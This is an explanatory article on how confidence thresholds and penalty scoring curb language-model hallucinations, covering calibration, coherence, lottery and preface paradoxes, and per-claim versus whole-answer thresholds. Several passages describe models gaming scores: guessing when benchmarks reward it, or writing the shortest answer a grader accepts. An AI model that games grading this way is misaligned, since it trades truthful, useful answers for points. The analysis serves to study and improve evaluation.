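# Keeping long outputs from language models consistent under confidence thresholds

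## Confidence thresholds and what consistency means

A confidence threshold is a rule under which a language model asserts a claim only if the probability that the claim is true exceeds a fixed value, say 0.75, and otherwise abstains, for instance by answering "I don't know". (A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one.) The rule is a remedy for hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. It is easy to state and justify for a single question with a single answer, but long answers are harder. A biography or a page of reasoning can contain dozens of claims, which have to be consistent with one another as well as individually probable, and a probability threshold does not obviously ensure that consistency.

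### When it pays to answer

The rule in its current form comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They point out that most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Under that grading, a model should always guess, however little it knows. OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. Guessing a date gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while admitting ignorance gives it none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

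The effect shows up in real scores. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy o4-mini wins. Deduct one point for each error, though, and it ends up at −51 per 100 questions, against −4 for the newer model. (Both totals are worse than the zero that a model would earn by abstaining throughout, but the standard version of the test does not tell a model that errors cost anything.)

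Exams have long penalized wrong answers; examples include India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty so that the model can act on it. They propose appending to each question the sentence "Answer only if you are > t confident", followed by the scoring. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points.

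That fraction makes t the break-even point. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. With probability p the model gains 1 point, and with probability 1 − p it loses t/(1 − t), so its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p(1-t)-(1-p)t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

The denominator is positive for every t below 1, so the expected score for answering is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. Abstaining scores zero. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering when p exceeds t and abstaining when p is below t. At p = t, both choices have the same expected score. He, He and colleagues (2026) give the same derivation in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* and use the result to train a model to follow whatever threshold the user states.

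At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70%, it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, the expected gains and losses cancel.

The choice of t thus reflects how bad an error is judged to be. At a threshold of 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, and at 0.9 it is nine times the reward. No single value suits every use. In the revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. They also concede that users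 rarely state a threshold in ordinary requests, so a test that states one is somewhat unlike everyday use.

The revised version favors a different scoring because its incentives are easier to understand. A correct answer still earns 1, but a mistake now earns 0 and abstaining earns t. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when p > t. With t = 0.75, "I don't know" earns three quarters of a point, so answering is better only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The two scorings are equivalent because subtracting t from every score in the second and dividing by 1 − t gives the first. Since 1 − t is positive, neither step changes which option has the highest expected score.

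Other rescalings are in use, including one in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that runs from −1 to +1. The original penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1 (at t = 0.99 a mistake loses 99 points), and penalties this large can destabilise training, so He and colleagues shrink the scores at high thresholds. The last row of the table shows the simplest version of their scaling, which multiplies every score by 1 − t.

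| Scoring | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) | (p − t)/(1 − t) |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | t | 0 | p |
| From −1 to +1 | 1 | 2t − 1 | −1 | 2p − 1 |
| Penalty, scaled down | 1 − t | 0 | −t | p − t |

In each row, answering beats abstaining exactly when p exceeds t.

All of this assumes that p is the real chance that the answer is right, but a model has only an estimate of it. Suppose a model estimates a 0.9 chance of being right on each question in a batch but gets only 60% of them right. With a penalty of 3 points per error, its estimate implies an average gain of 0.6 points per question, but it actually loses an average of 0.6. Something like this happens in practice. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 all scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error,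 so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

The scoring also has only three outcomes, so a birth year that is off by one is penalized as much as one that is off by forty. And it assumes a single answer. Kalai and colleagues consider a request to write a biography and count any response with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they grant that it would be natural to count the number of errors. Assessing a long answer in more detail requires breaking it into parts.

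### Claims, confidences and their properties

A *claim* is a single statement, taken from an answer, that can be true or false on its own. The sentence "Born in Leeds, she trained as a chemist" contains two claims. A claim's *confidence* is the probability that a model, or a procedure applied to it, assigns to the claim being true. For example, the model might state this probability, or a separate program might estimate it from how often the model repeats the claim when asked again.

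Confidences are *calibrated* if they match frequencies, so about 90% of the claims given a confidence of 0.9 are true, and about 60% of those given 0.6. Kalai and colleagues take this standard from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who framed it for weather forecasts in 1982. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. One who looks up how often it rains in a town and gives that figure every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

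Calibration gives the threshold a meaning. If a model has calibrated confidences and asserts only claims above t, then on average at least a fraction t of its assertions are true, because each claim had a better than t chance of being true. He et al. derive this for question answering and add that it describes an ideal case, since a trained model may follow the rule imperfectly and its uncertainty estimates may be off. Even in the ideal case, the guarantee applies to a large pool of claims, so the false ones could all land in the same answer.

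Confidences are *coherent* if together they obey the laws of probability. The confidences in a claim and its negation must sum to 1, so a model that gives 0.8 to "she was born in 1920" and 0.4 to "she was not born in 1920" is incoherent. A claim also cannot have a higher confidence than something that follows from it, so "born in 1920" cannot get a higher number than "born in the 1920s". One can check coherence without knowing any facts about the woman, but checking calibration requires knowing whether many claims are true.

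A set of claims is *consistent* if they could all be true together, given what one takes as certain. What one takes as certain usually includes arithmetic and the calendar, and often the facts a user has supplied in the question. For example, "she was born in 1920" and "she turned 40 in 1950" contradict each other only if we take arithmetic as certain.

These properties are easy to confuse, partly because a good answer would have all of them. Truth and consistency belong to claims. A true answer is always consistent (provided the background assumed to be certain is also true), because all its claims hold together in the actual world. But a consistent answer can be badly wrong. For example, a model that confuses two people of the same name can produce a consistent biography of the wrong one, in which all the dates agree with each other but none is right for the intended person. A search for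 contradictions can therefore prove that an answer contains a falsehood, but not that it is free of them.

Calibration and coherence are properties of a model's confidence scores, and neither makes its answers true. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that answers every question wrongly but has zero calibration error because it reports 0% confidence each time. A model that is always right and reports 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error. They use this example to argue against treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination. Under any confidence threshold, both models would decline to answer, which is desirable only for the first.

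A calibrated model can still be incoherent. Suppose a model assigns 0.9 confidence to each of ten claims. Two of them are "she was born in 1920" and "she was not born in 1920", so exactly one of those is true, and the other eight are also true. The model is perfectly calibrated because nine of the ten claims are true, but it is incoherent because its confidences in a claim and its negation should sum to 1. Coherent confidences can also be miscalibrated. If a forecaster gives rain 0.99 and no rain 0.01 every day, but it rains only every second day, the forecasts are coherent but badly miscalibrated.

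The word "consistency" can be confusing in this literature because it has more than one meaning. *Self-consistency* is a voting method in which the model answers the same question several times and the most frequent final answer is chosen. This tests whether separate attempts agree, not whether the claims within one answer can all be true. A model may repeat the same false date or the same self-contradictory paragraph in every attempt. Kalai and colleagues use the word in a related way in the *Nature* version, where they test a simple safeguard. The model writes two independent responses to a question, judges whether they are consistent with each other, and abstains if they are not.

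Some theoretical papers use "consistency" to mean avoiding invalid outputs. Kalai and colleagues describe work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas on a trade-off between consistency in this sense and breadth, meaning the diversity of what a model can produce. A single false statement would count against a model under this definition, but under the one given above it is consistent on its own as long as it could have been true.

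### A biography with three claims

Suppose a user asks for a short life of the director of some institute, and the model's draft contains these claims, each with its confidence:

| Claim | Confidence | Expected score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1920 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 |
| She was appointed director in 1950 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 |
| She was aged 35 when appointed | 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 |

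Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. If she was born in 1920 and took the post in 1950, she was 29 or 30 at the time. If she was born in 1920 and took the post at 35, she was appointed in 1955 or 1956. If she was 35 when she was appointed in 1950, she was born in 1914 or 1915. A reader can find the contradiction by subtraction, without knowing anything about the woman.

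Each claim nevertheless exceeds the threshold of 0.75 and has a positive expected score when a mistake loses 3 points. A model that applies the rule claim by claim will therefore assert all three and produce a biography that contradicts itself. Philosophers have long argued over related puzzles, the lottery and preface paradoxes, in which claims that are each probable cannot all be true. The remaining question is whether the problem with the biography comes from the threshold or from the three confidence estimates.

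## When claims that are each probable contradict one another

The fault in the biography lies in its confidences, because no coherent set of probabilities could give all three claims values that high. But even a model that gets every probability right and follows its threshold exactly can contradict itself. The standard example is a lottery.

### The lottery and the preface

In a fair lottery with 20 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 19/20 chance of losing, or 0.95. A model that is given these facts and asserts any claim whose probability exceeds 0.9 will therefore assert of each ticket that it will lose. Together, these claims contradict the given fact that one ticket will win.

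The philosopher Henry Kyburg published this *lottery paradox* in 1961, with a larger lottery. It draws a contradiction from three principles that each look reasonable:

- **Threshold:** it is rational to accept a claim whose probability exceeds some high value.
- **Conjunction:** if it is rational to accept each of two claims, it is rational to accept that both are true.
- **No contradictions:** it is never rational to accept a contradiction.

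The threshold principle lets us accept "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on. The conjunction principle lets us combine these, one at a time, into "all 20 tickets will lose". But "one ticket will win" is certain, so it passes the threshold too. Adding it to the conjunction produces a contradiction, so we must reject at least one of the principles.

Some philosophers reject the threshold. They think it is enough to regard a very probable claim as very probable, and that also "accepting" it adds nothing. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, defends thresholds for AI systems on practical grounds. Engineers designing a part take the strength of the material as given, even though the figure could be wrong, and scientists mostly state their results without attaching probabilities. His threshold depends on the stakes: if they never exceed 10 to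 1, a probability above 0.9 can be treated as 1.

Kyburg instead gives up the rule that accepting two claims means accepting their conjunction. He would say flatly of any one ticket that it will not win. If asked whether two particular tickets will both lose, he would say that he doesn't know and give the probability. In the 20-ticket lottery, that probability is 18/20 = 0.9, which does not exceed the threshold. This approach works well enough for a system that answers one question at a time, but it is harder to accept in a biography, where the reader will naturally combine the claims.

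The same pattern that appears in lotteries also turns up in ordinary knowledge. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (Doerpmund, 2013) repeats an example from the computer scientist David Poole, in which a program knows only that Tweety is a bird. Emus and penguins are unusual birds because they don't fly, and hummingbirds are unusual because of their size. Every kind of bird is unusual in some way, so the program rules out each kind in turn until none is left. A model that dismisses each diagnosis in a long list as unlikely can make the same mistake.

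The *preface paradox*, which the logician David Makinson published in 1965, looks similar. An author believes each of the many statements in a new book. But the author's earlier books also seemed correct at publication, and readers found mistakes in them. So the author has good reason to believe at least one statement in the new book is false, and might say so in the preface. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet Makinson calls the author's approach "eminently rational" in a passage that Doerpmund quotes.

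The 20 lottery claims contradict something the model knows for certain, so one of them is false however the draw turns out. The statements in the book could all be true, since they contradict nothing the author knows. They become inconsistent only when the author adds the admission of error, which is itself merely probable.

The philosopher John Pollock instead treated lotteries and books differently. When one lottery ticket loses, each remaining ticket becomes more likely to win, so the claims that each ticket will lose count against one another. In a book, confirming one statement tends to make the others more credible. Pollock therefore held that one should withhold judgment about every ticket but keep believing the book's statements and drop the admission that it contains errors.

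Doerpmund objects with the example of a million-ticket lottery in which one draw in a hundred has no winner. Here too, each losing ticket raises the other tickets' chances of winning, yet all the tickets could lose. Once all but one have lost, it is about 10,000 times more likely that the draw has no winner than that the last ticket wins. Claims can therefore make one another less probable and still be consistent.

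In a later paper, *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, Makinson concludes that conjunction is unreliable when conclusions are uncertain, and that it can be rational to hold an inconsistent set of beliefs. The practical question is how often a confidence threshold leads a model to make inconsistent claims in a long answer.

### How many claims a contradiction needs

Suppose that k claims cannot all be true, and that a model's confidences in them, p₁ to pₖ, are coherent. In every situation the model treats as possible, at least one of the claims is false. The number of false claims is therefore always 1 or more, so its average is also at least 1. That average is the sum of the claims' individual probabilities of being false, whether or not the claims are independent. So

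$$(1-p_1)+(1-p_2)+\dots+(1-p_k)\;\ge\;1.$$

The k claims' probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, so at least one claim has a probability of at least 1/k of being false. Confidence in that claim is therefore at most 1 − 1/k.

Now suppose that all k claims pass a per-claim threshold t, meaning that the model asserts each claim if its own confidence exceeds t, whatever else it asserts. Each claim then has a probability below 1 − t of being false, so the sum is below k(1 − t). Since the sum is also at least 1,

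$$k(1-t) > 1, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad k > \frac{1}{1-t}.$$

If the confidences are coherent, a threshold of t therefore rules out any contradiction among 1/(1 − t) or fewer claims. This limit is one more than t/(1 − t), the number of points deducted for a mistake under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

| Threshold | Points lost per mistake | Contradictions excluded | Smallest lottery that causes one |
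|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | up to 2 claims | 3 tickets, each losing with probability 0.667 |
| 0.75 | 3 | up to 4 claims | 5 tickets, 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 9 | up to 10 claims | 11 tickets, 0.909 |
| 0.95 | 19 | up to 20 claims | 21 tickets, 0.952 |
| 0.99 | 99 | up to 100 claims | 101 tickets, 0.990 |

The last column shows that the limit cannot be improved. With 11 tickets, each loses with probability 10/11, or about 0.909, so at a threshold of 0.9 the model asserts all 11 claims and contradicts itself. With 10 tickets, each loses with probability exactly 0.9, which does not exceed the threshold, so the model abstains. Raising the threshold only increases the number of tickets needed to produce a contradiction. A threshold of 0.95 prevents one with 20 tickets but not with 21, and no threshold below 1 prevents one in every lottery.

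Scoring each claim separately does nothing to discourage these contradictions. In the 20-ticket lottery with t = 0.9, a model that asserts all 20 claims is right 19 times and wrong once, so it earns 19 − 9 = 10 points whichever ticket wins. Leaving out any one claim would make the rest consistent, but it would lower the model's expected score to 9.5.

The inequality is a special case of an older result about arguments. *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) defines a statement's uncertainty as the probability that it is false. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this theorem to Patrick Suppes, in 1966. If the premises contradict one another, they entail a contradiction, which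 has an uncertainty of 1, so their uncertainties must add up to at least 1.

Adams and Levine apply the theorem to the lottery paradox. If every premise has uncertainty ε and the conclusion depends on all of them, one can rule out a totally improbable conclusion only with at most 1/ε premises. At a threshold of t, each claim's uncertainty is below 1 − t, which gives the limit in the table.

Philosophers have also used the paradoxes to study belief. John Locke proposed that to believe something is to be sufficiently confident of it, and Richard Foley later developed the idea. A confidence threshold turns it into an instruction. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999) built on Foley's work in *The Preface, the Lottery, and the Logic of Belief*, using versions of both paradoxes to chart how belief relates to degrees of confidence. The bound implies, for example, that someone with coherent confidences who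 believes of each ticket in an 11-ticket lottery that it will lose must have a threshold below 10/11.

The bound depends on the number of claims in the contradiction, not on the length of the answer. Suppose a biography contains 200 claims, and a model with coherent confidences has applied a threshold of 0.9 to each. Then no group of ten or fewer claims can be contradictory. This rules out many of the contradictions a reader would notice, such as two different birth years or an age that doesn't fit the dates.

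Contradictions among many claims can still get through. For example, if twelve monthly sales figures in a table don't add up to the annual total, the contradiction involves 13 claims. If each has a confidence of 0.92, their probabilities of being false add up to 13 × 0.08 = 1.04, which is more than 1. The confidences can therefore be coherent, and all 13 claims pass a threshold of 0.9. Long lists of alternatives, as in the bird example, carry the same risk. A longer answer has more room for contradictions of this size, but length alone doesn't create them.

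The count includes everything the contradiction depends on, except what is certain. The claims in the sales table contradict one another by arithmetic alone, which is certain and so isn't counted. If a contradiction also depends on a date that the model took from a web page, the date counts as one more claim, with its own probability of being false.

### What is wrong with the biography

The model gave the biography's three claims confidences of 0.95 (born in 1920), 0.90 (appointed in 1950) and 0.80 (aged 35 when appointed). Their probabilities of being false add up to 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.35, which is the expected number of false claims. But the three claims cannot all be true, so that number should be at least 1, and no evidence about the woman could justify all three confidences.

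The same test works for any three claims that cannot all be true. If each has a confidence above 2/3, at least one of the confidences is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. If the confidences in the birth year and the appointment are right, those two claims are both true with probability at least 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85, so the probability that she was 35 is at most 0.15. If the confidences in the birth year and the age are right, the probability that she was appointed in 1950 is at most 0.25. If the confidences in the appointment and the age are right, the probability that she was born in 1920 is at most 0.30. Deciding which confidence to lower requires evidence about her life.

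Raising the threshold to 0.8 would resolve this contradiction, but only because one claim has a lower confidence than the other two. The model would no longer assert that she was 35, since that claim's confidence of 0.80 does not exceed the threshold, and the two remaining claims are consistent. If the model had given all three claims 0.97, they would all have passed even a threshold of 0.95. The higher threshold would also remove every other claim in the draft with a confidence between 0.75 and 0.8, including claims unrelated to her age. Of the three claims, it would remove the one the model was least sure of, which is not necessarily the false one.

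The original threshold of 0.75 would have been high enough if the confidences had been coherent. At least one of the three claims would then have had a confidence of 2/3 or less, and the model would have withheld it. The fault is the incoherence, which raising the threshold does not correct. Instructing a model to answer only above 75% confidence does not make its confidences coherent either.

### Fifty claims at 95 percent

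The preface paradox survives even when the confidences are coherent and calibrated. Suppose an answer contains 50 claims, each with a confidence of 0.95, and that they are independent, meaning that whether one is true has no bearing on the others. The probability that all 50 are true is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077.$$

The probability that at least one is false is therefore about 0.923. At a threshold of 0.9, the model should assert each of the 50 claims and also assert that at least one of them is false. These 51 claims cannot all be true, even though their probabilities are consistent with one another. The bound allows this because it rules out only contradictions among ten or fewer claims.

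If claims are independent and each has a 0.95 probability of being true, the statement that at least one of them is false passes a threshold of 0.9 once there are 45 claims. That statement is already more likely true than false at 14 claims.

Leaving out the admission would make the answer consistent but no more accurate. On average, 2.5 of its 50 claims would still be false, and the reader would no longer have the warning. In the lottery, by contrast, the model has to give up one of the 20 claims, because some ticket is certain to win whether or not the model mentions it.

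The figure of 0.077 depends on independence, which is often unrealistic for claims in the same answer. A model that describes the wrong person may get the birth year, the birthplace and the career wrong together. Adams and Levine deliberately avoid assuming independence, because they want to know what logic alone guarantees. Without it, the probability that k claims are all true can lie anywhere between two limits:

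$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)\Big)\;\le\;P(\text{all true})\;\le\;\min(p_1,\dots,p_k).$$

The lower limit comes from the uncertainty theorem, since the probability that something is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. The upper limit holds because a set of claims cannot be more probable than its least probable member. For claims that each have a confidence of 0.95, the probability that all are true is:

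| Number of claims | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

If errors always occur together, 95% of the 50-claim answers are entirely correct and the other 5% are entirely wrong. If errors are spread evenly, every answer contains two or three. The confidence in each claim is 95% in both cases and can be perfectly calibrated in both. When errors occur together, the probability that an answer contains a false claim is only 0.05, so the preface paradox doesn't arise.

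A confidence threshold can guarantee that claims are consistent without making it likely that they are all true. When k claims each have a probability above t, the probability that they are all true is greater than 1 − k(1 − t). If k is at most 1/(1 − t), the claims cannot contradict one another, because the probability that they are all true is above zero. But that probability may be only just above zero. For example, ten claims with confidences slightly over 0.9 must be consistent, but it may still be almost certain that at least one is false.

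A conclusion is much safer when it doesn't depend on every claim being true. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. Some of the reports are probably wrong, so it would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats. Concluding that at least 600 are is much more reasonable, because that could be false only if 30 or more of the 629 reports were wrong.

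Suppose each of the 629 reports has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong reports is then 6.29, so the probability that 30 or more are wrong is at most 6.29/30, or about 21%. The probability that at least 600 are right is therefore at least 0.79, whether or not the errors are independent. The 1% error rate alone doesn't guarantee any positive probability that all 629 are right. By the same reasoning, if an answer contains 50 claims that each have a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that at least 40 are true is at least 0.77.

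### False claims and answers that contain one

Developers meet the same gap when they measure how often their models are wrong. They can count the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain at least one false claim, and the two can change by quite different amounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per answer. The test deliberately focused on difficult cases, using conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models.

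Longer answers can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. Suppose the share of false claims falls from 4% to 3%, while the average answer grows from 30 claims to 40. The expected number of errors per answer stays at 1.2. If the claims are independent, about 70% of answers contain at least one error in both cases.

The share of incorrect claims can also be very different from the share of answers that contain an error. According to the AI news site Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 Thinking reported that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of answers contained at least one major error. The figures for its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, were 1.5% and 8.8%. The share of incorrect claims fell by almost half, while the share of answers with a major error fell by about a third.

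These figures also limit how the errors can be distributed. The share of answers with an error cannot exceed the average number of errors per answer. If both figures count the same errors in the same answers, GPT-5.2's answers must therefore contain at least 5.8/0.8, or about seven, claims on average. If they contain many more than that, some answers must have more than one error, as we would expect when one mistake leads to others.

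A "hallucination rate" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to answers or claims. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. If 4.2% of answers contain an error, that is about one answer in 24. If 4.2% of claims are false and the claims are independent, more than half of 20-claim answers contain an error.

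## Choosing what the threshold applies to

A confidence threshold, like an error rate, can apply to single claims or to whole answers. A developer who wants a model to assert only what is more than 90% likely to be true must choose which. The 20-ticket lottery shows why this choice matters. Suppose the model knows that the draw is fair and that exactly one ticket will win. It can only make the 20 claims "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on, and a probability must be greater than 0.9 to pass the threshold.

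### Each claim on its own

A per-claim threshold, as we have seen, lets all 20 claims through, although they cannot all be true.

An obvious repair is to keep the per-claim threshold but skip any claim that would contradict what the model already accepts. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Acceptance*, considers this rule and finds it inadequate. If the model accepts that one of 20 lottery tickets will win and starts from ticket 1, it asserts that tickets 1 to 19 will lose, then has to skip the claim that ticket 20 will lose. Its answer is consistent, but it implies that ticket 20 will win, which has only a 1 in 20 chance of being right. Had the model started from ticket 20, its answer would have implied that ticket 1 will win.

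Kyburg also examines a proposal by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who would accept a probable claim only if it is more probable than every claim that competes with it. In a fair lottery the ticket claims all tie, so the model accepts none of them. Kyburg objects that if the lottery is slightly biased, the rule still leads to an improbable conclusion. If the tickets' chances of winning rise in equal steps from 4.05% for ticket 1 to 5.95% for ticket 20, ticket 1 is the most likely to lose, so we accept that it will. Ticket 2 is then the most likely loser of those left, and so on, until we conclude that ticket 20 will win, which has a probability of 5.95%.

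### Supposing the earlier claims true

Under a sequential threshold, the model asserts a claim if its probability, supposing all earlier asserted claims true, exceeds t. Teng (2013), in *Possible World Partition Sequences*, gives a formal definition. Write c₁, c₂ and so on for the claims in the order the model asserts them, and P(A | B) for the probability of A supposing B. The nth claim then has to satisfy

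$$P(c_n \mid c_1,\dots,c_{n-1}) > t.$$

Once the model has accepted a claim, it ignores every possibility in which that claim is false.

In the lottery, suppose the model has already asserted that n tickets will lose. The winner must then be one of the other 20 − n, each equally likely, so the next ticket loses with probability 1 − 1/(20 − n). That is 0.95 for the first ticket, 18/19 or about 0.947 for the second, and 10/11 or about 0.909 for the tenth. For the eleventh it is exactly 0.9, and the model stops. It has asserted 10 claims, which are all true if the winner is among the other 10 tickets, so their joint probability is 0.5. (Teng lets a claim pass when its probability equals the threshold. Her version would give 11 claims with a joint probability of 0.45.)

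Teng's example has 100 tickets and a threshold of 98/99. The model can rule out any two tickets, but not a third. Teng says we would be willing to say that someone who holds two tickets will lose, but not someone who holds three.

Claims that pass a sequential threshold cannot contradict one another. The chain rule of probability gives

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n)=P(c_1)\times P(c_2\mid c_1)\times\dots\times P(c_n\mid c_1,\dots,c_{n-1}) > t^n,$$

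because each of the n factors exceeds t. Since tⁿ is greater than zero, there is at least one possible situation in which all n claims are true. This holds for answers of any length and doesn't require the claims to be independent.

Passing the threshold at every step guarantees consistency but gives only a weak guarantee that all the claims are true. At t = 0.9, the chain rule guarantees a joint probability of only about 0.35 for 10 claims (in the lottery it is 0.5) and about 0.005 for 50. A long answer can therefore pass at every step and still be almost certain to contain a mistake. To guarantee a joint probability of at least 0.9 for n claims, a developer would have to raise the threshold for each step to the nth root of 0.9, which is about 0.9895 for 10 claims and 0.9979 for 50.

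The other weakness is that the answer depends on the order of the questions. The model could rule out any 10 of the 20 tickets, which makes 184,756 possible answers. If a user asks about the tickets in ascending order and then, in a new conversation, in descending order, the model will first say that tickets 1 to 10 will lose and then that tickets 11 to 20 will. Each answer is consistent, but together they rule out every ticket. Kyburg notes that the same difficulty arises in default logic, a formal system for reasoning with rules that have exceptions, where it is called "multiple extensions". Combining all the possible answers brings the contradiction back, and keeping only what they have in common leaves no claims that particular tickets will lose.

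The biography behaves the same way. Its claims were that the director was born in 1920 (confidence 0.95), was appointed in 1950 (0.90) and was 35 at the time (0.80), with a threshold of 0.75. Any two of these confidences are coherent together, and the first two claims pass in any order. (The case closest to the threshold is her age given the appointment year, with a conditional probability of at least 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78.) The remaining claim contradicts them, so its probability is then zero and the model withholds it. The draft therefore omits her age if it opens with her birth and appointment, but omits her birth year if it opens "Appointed at 35, in 1950".

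Most biographies begin with the birth, so a false birth year could exclude later true claims. Considering the claims in order of confidence, from highest to lowest, would be more sensible, and in this case it removes the age. That doesn't help in the lottery, where every claim has the same confidence. Even when confidence differs, the claim with the lowest confidence may not be the false one.

### Writing a claim is different from supposing it

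A sequential threshold requires a language model to suppose that the claims it has already written are true. When the model predicts the next piece of text, it conditions only on having written them, so ordinary prediction does not itself apply a sequential threshold.

In the lottery, supposing that ticket 1 loses lowers ticket 2's probability of losing from 0.95 to 0.947. Knowing only that the model wrote "ticket 1 will lose" before the draw leaves it at 0.95, because the sentence is not evidence about the draw. The gap grows with each claim. If we suppose that the first 19 tickets lose, the probability that ticket 20 loses is zero, but if we know only that the model wrote that they will, it is still 0.95. A model that took into account only that it had written its earlier claims, without supposing them true, would therefore pass all 20 claims, and the sequential threshold would have no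 effect.

Real models probably fall in between. Most of the text they learn from doesn't contradict itself, so having written "born in 1920" should make a matching age more likely to follow. But a false claim has the same effect, and the model may then invent details that fit it. Kalai and colleagues list such "snowballing" among the causes of hallucination that earlier researchers identified. To apply the rule as Teng defines it, a developer has to make the supposition explicit, for instance by asking, "Suppose she was born in 1920 and appointed in 1950. How likely is it that she was 35 when appointed?"

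### The answer as a whole

Under a whole-answer threshold, the model gives an answer only if the probability that all its claims are true exceeds t. A draft containing all 20 ticket claims has probability zero, so the model must withhold or shorten it. The probability that k particular tickets all lose is (20 − k)/20, which is 0.95 for one ticket and exactly 0.9 for two. The longest answer that passes therefore contains one claim, which could be about any of the 20 tickets.

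Applying the threshold to the whole response is closest to what Kalai and colleagues propose. In their 2025 paper, they ask a model for "the most useful response in which it is at least t confident", so the confidence applies to the response as a whole. The *Nature* version also gives each response a single score, and they say there that they deliberately sidestep the difficulty of responses that contain several claims.

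The price is length. If claims are independent, the longest answer that passes has this many claims:

| Confidence in each claim | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 28 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 287 | 105 |

If the probability that every claim in an answer is correct must exceed 0.9, a model that is 99% sure of each claim can make at most 10 independent claims, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904 and 0.99¹¹ is about 0.895. Dependence between errors can raise or lower this limit. If errors always occur together, the joint probability stays at 0.99, so an answer of any length passes. If they never occur together, 10 claims have a joint probability of exactly 0.9, so the limit drops to 9.

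The scoring also gives the model no reason to use all the length it is allowed. Under the penalty version at t = 0.9, the expected score for answering is (p − 0.9)/0.1, where p is the probability that the whole answer is right. A biography with one claim at 0.99 has an expected score of 0.9, while one with ten such claims has an expected score of about 0.04. A model that maximizes its score will therefore write the shortest biography the grader accepts. Getting the "most useful" response requires an additional rule, such as a minimum number of facts or a reward for each claim in a correct answer.

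Conformal filtering, which removes low-scoring claims at a cut-off set on labelled examples, can also target the whole answer.

### Asserting nothing about the tickets

Kyburg's objections to the consistency check and to Lehrer's rule suggest a more cautious approach, in which the model says nothing about any ticket. John Pollock's principle of collective defeat has this result. As Doerpmund states it, we are not justified in believing any claim in a set if the claims cannot all be true, removing any one would make the rest consistent, and we have equally good, independent reasons for each. The 20 ticket claims form such a set, given that one ticket wins. For any ticket, the other 19 claims imply that it will win, and the case for them is as good as the case for its losing.

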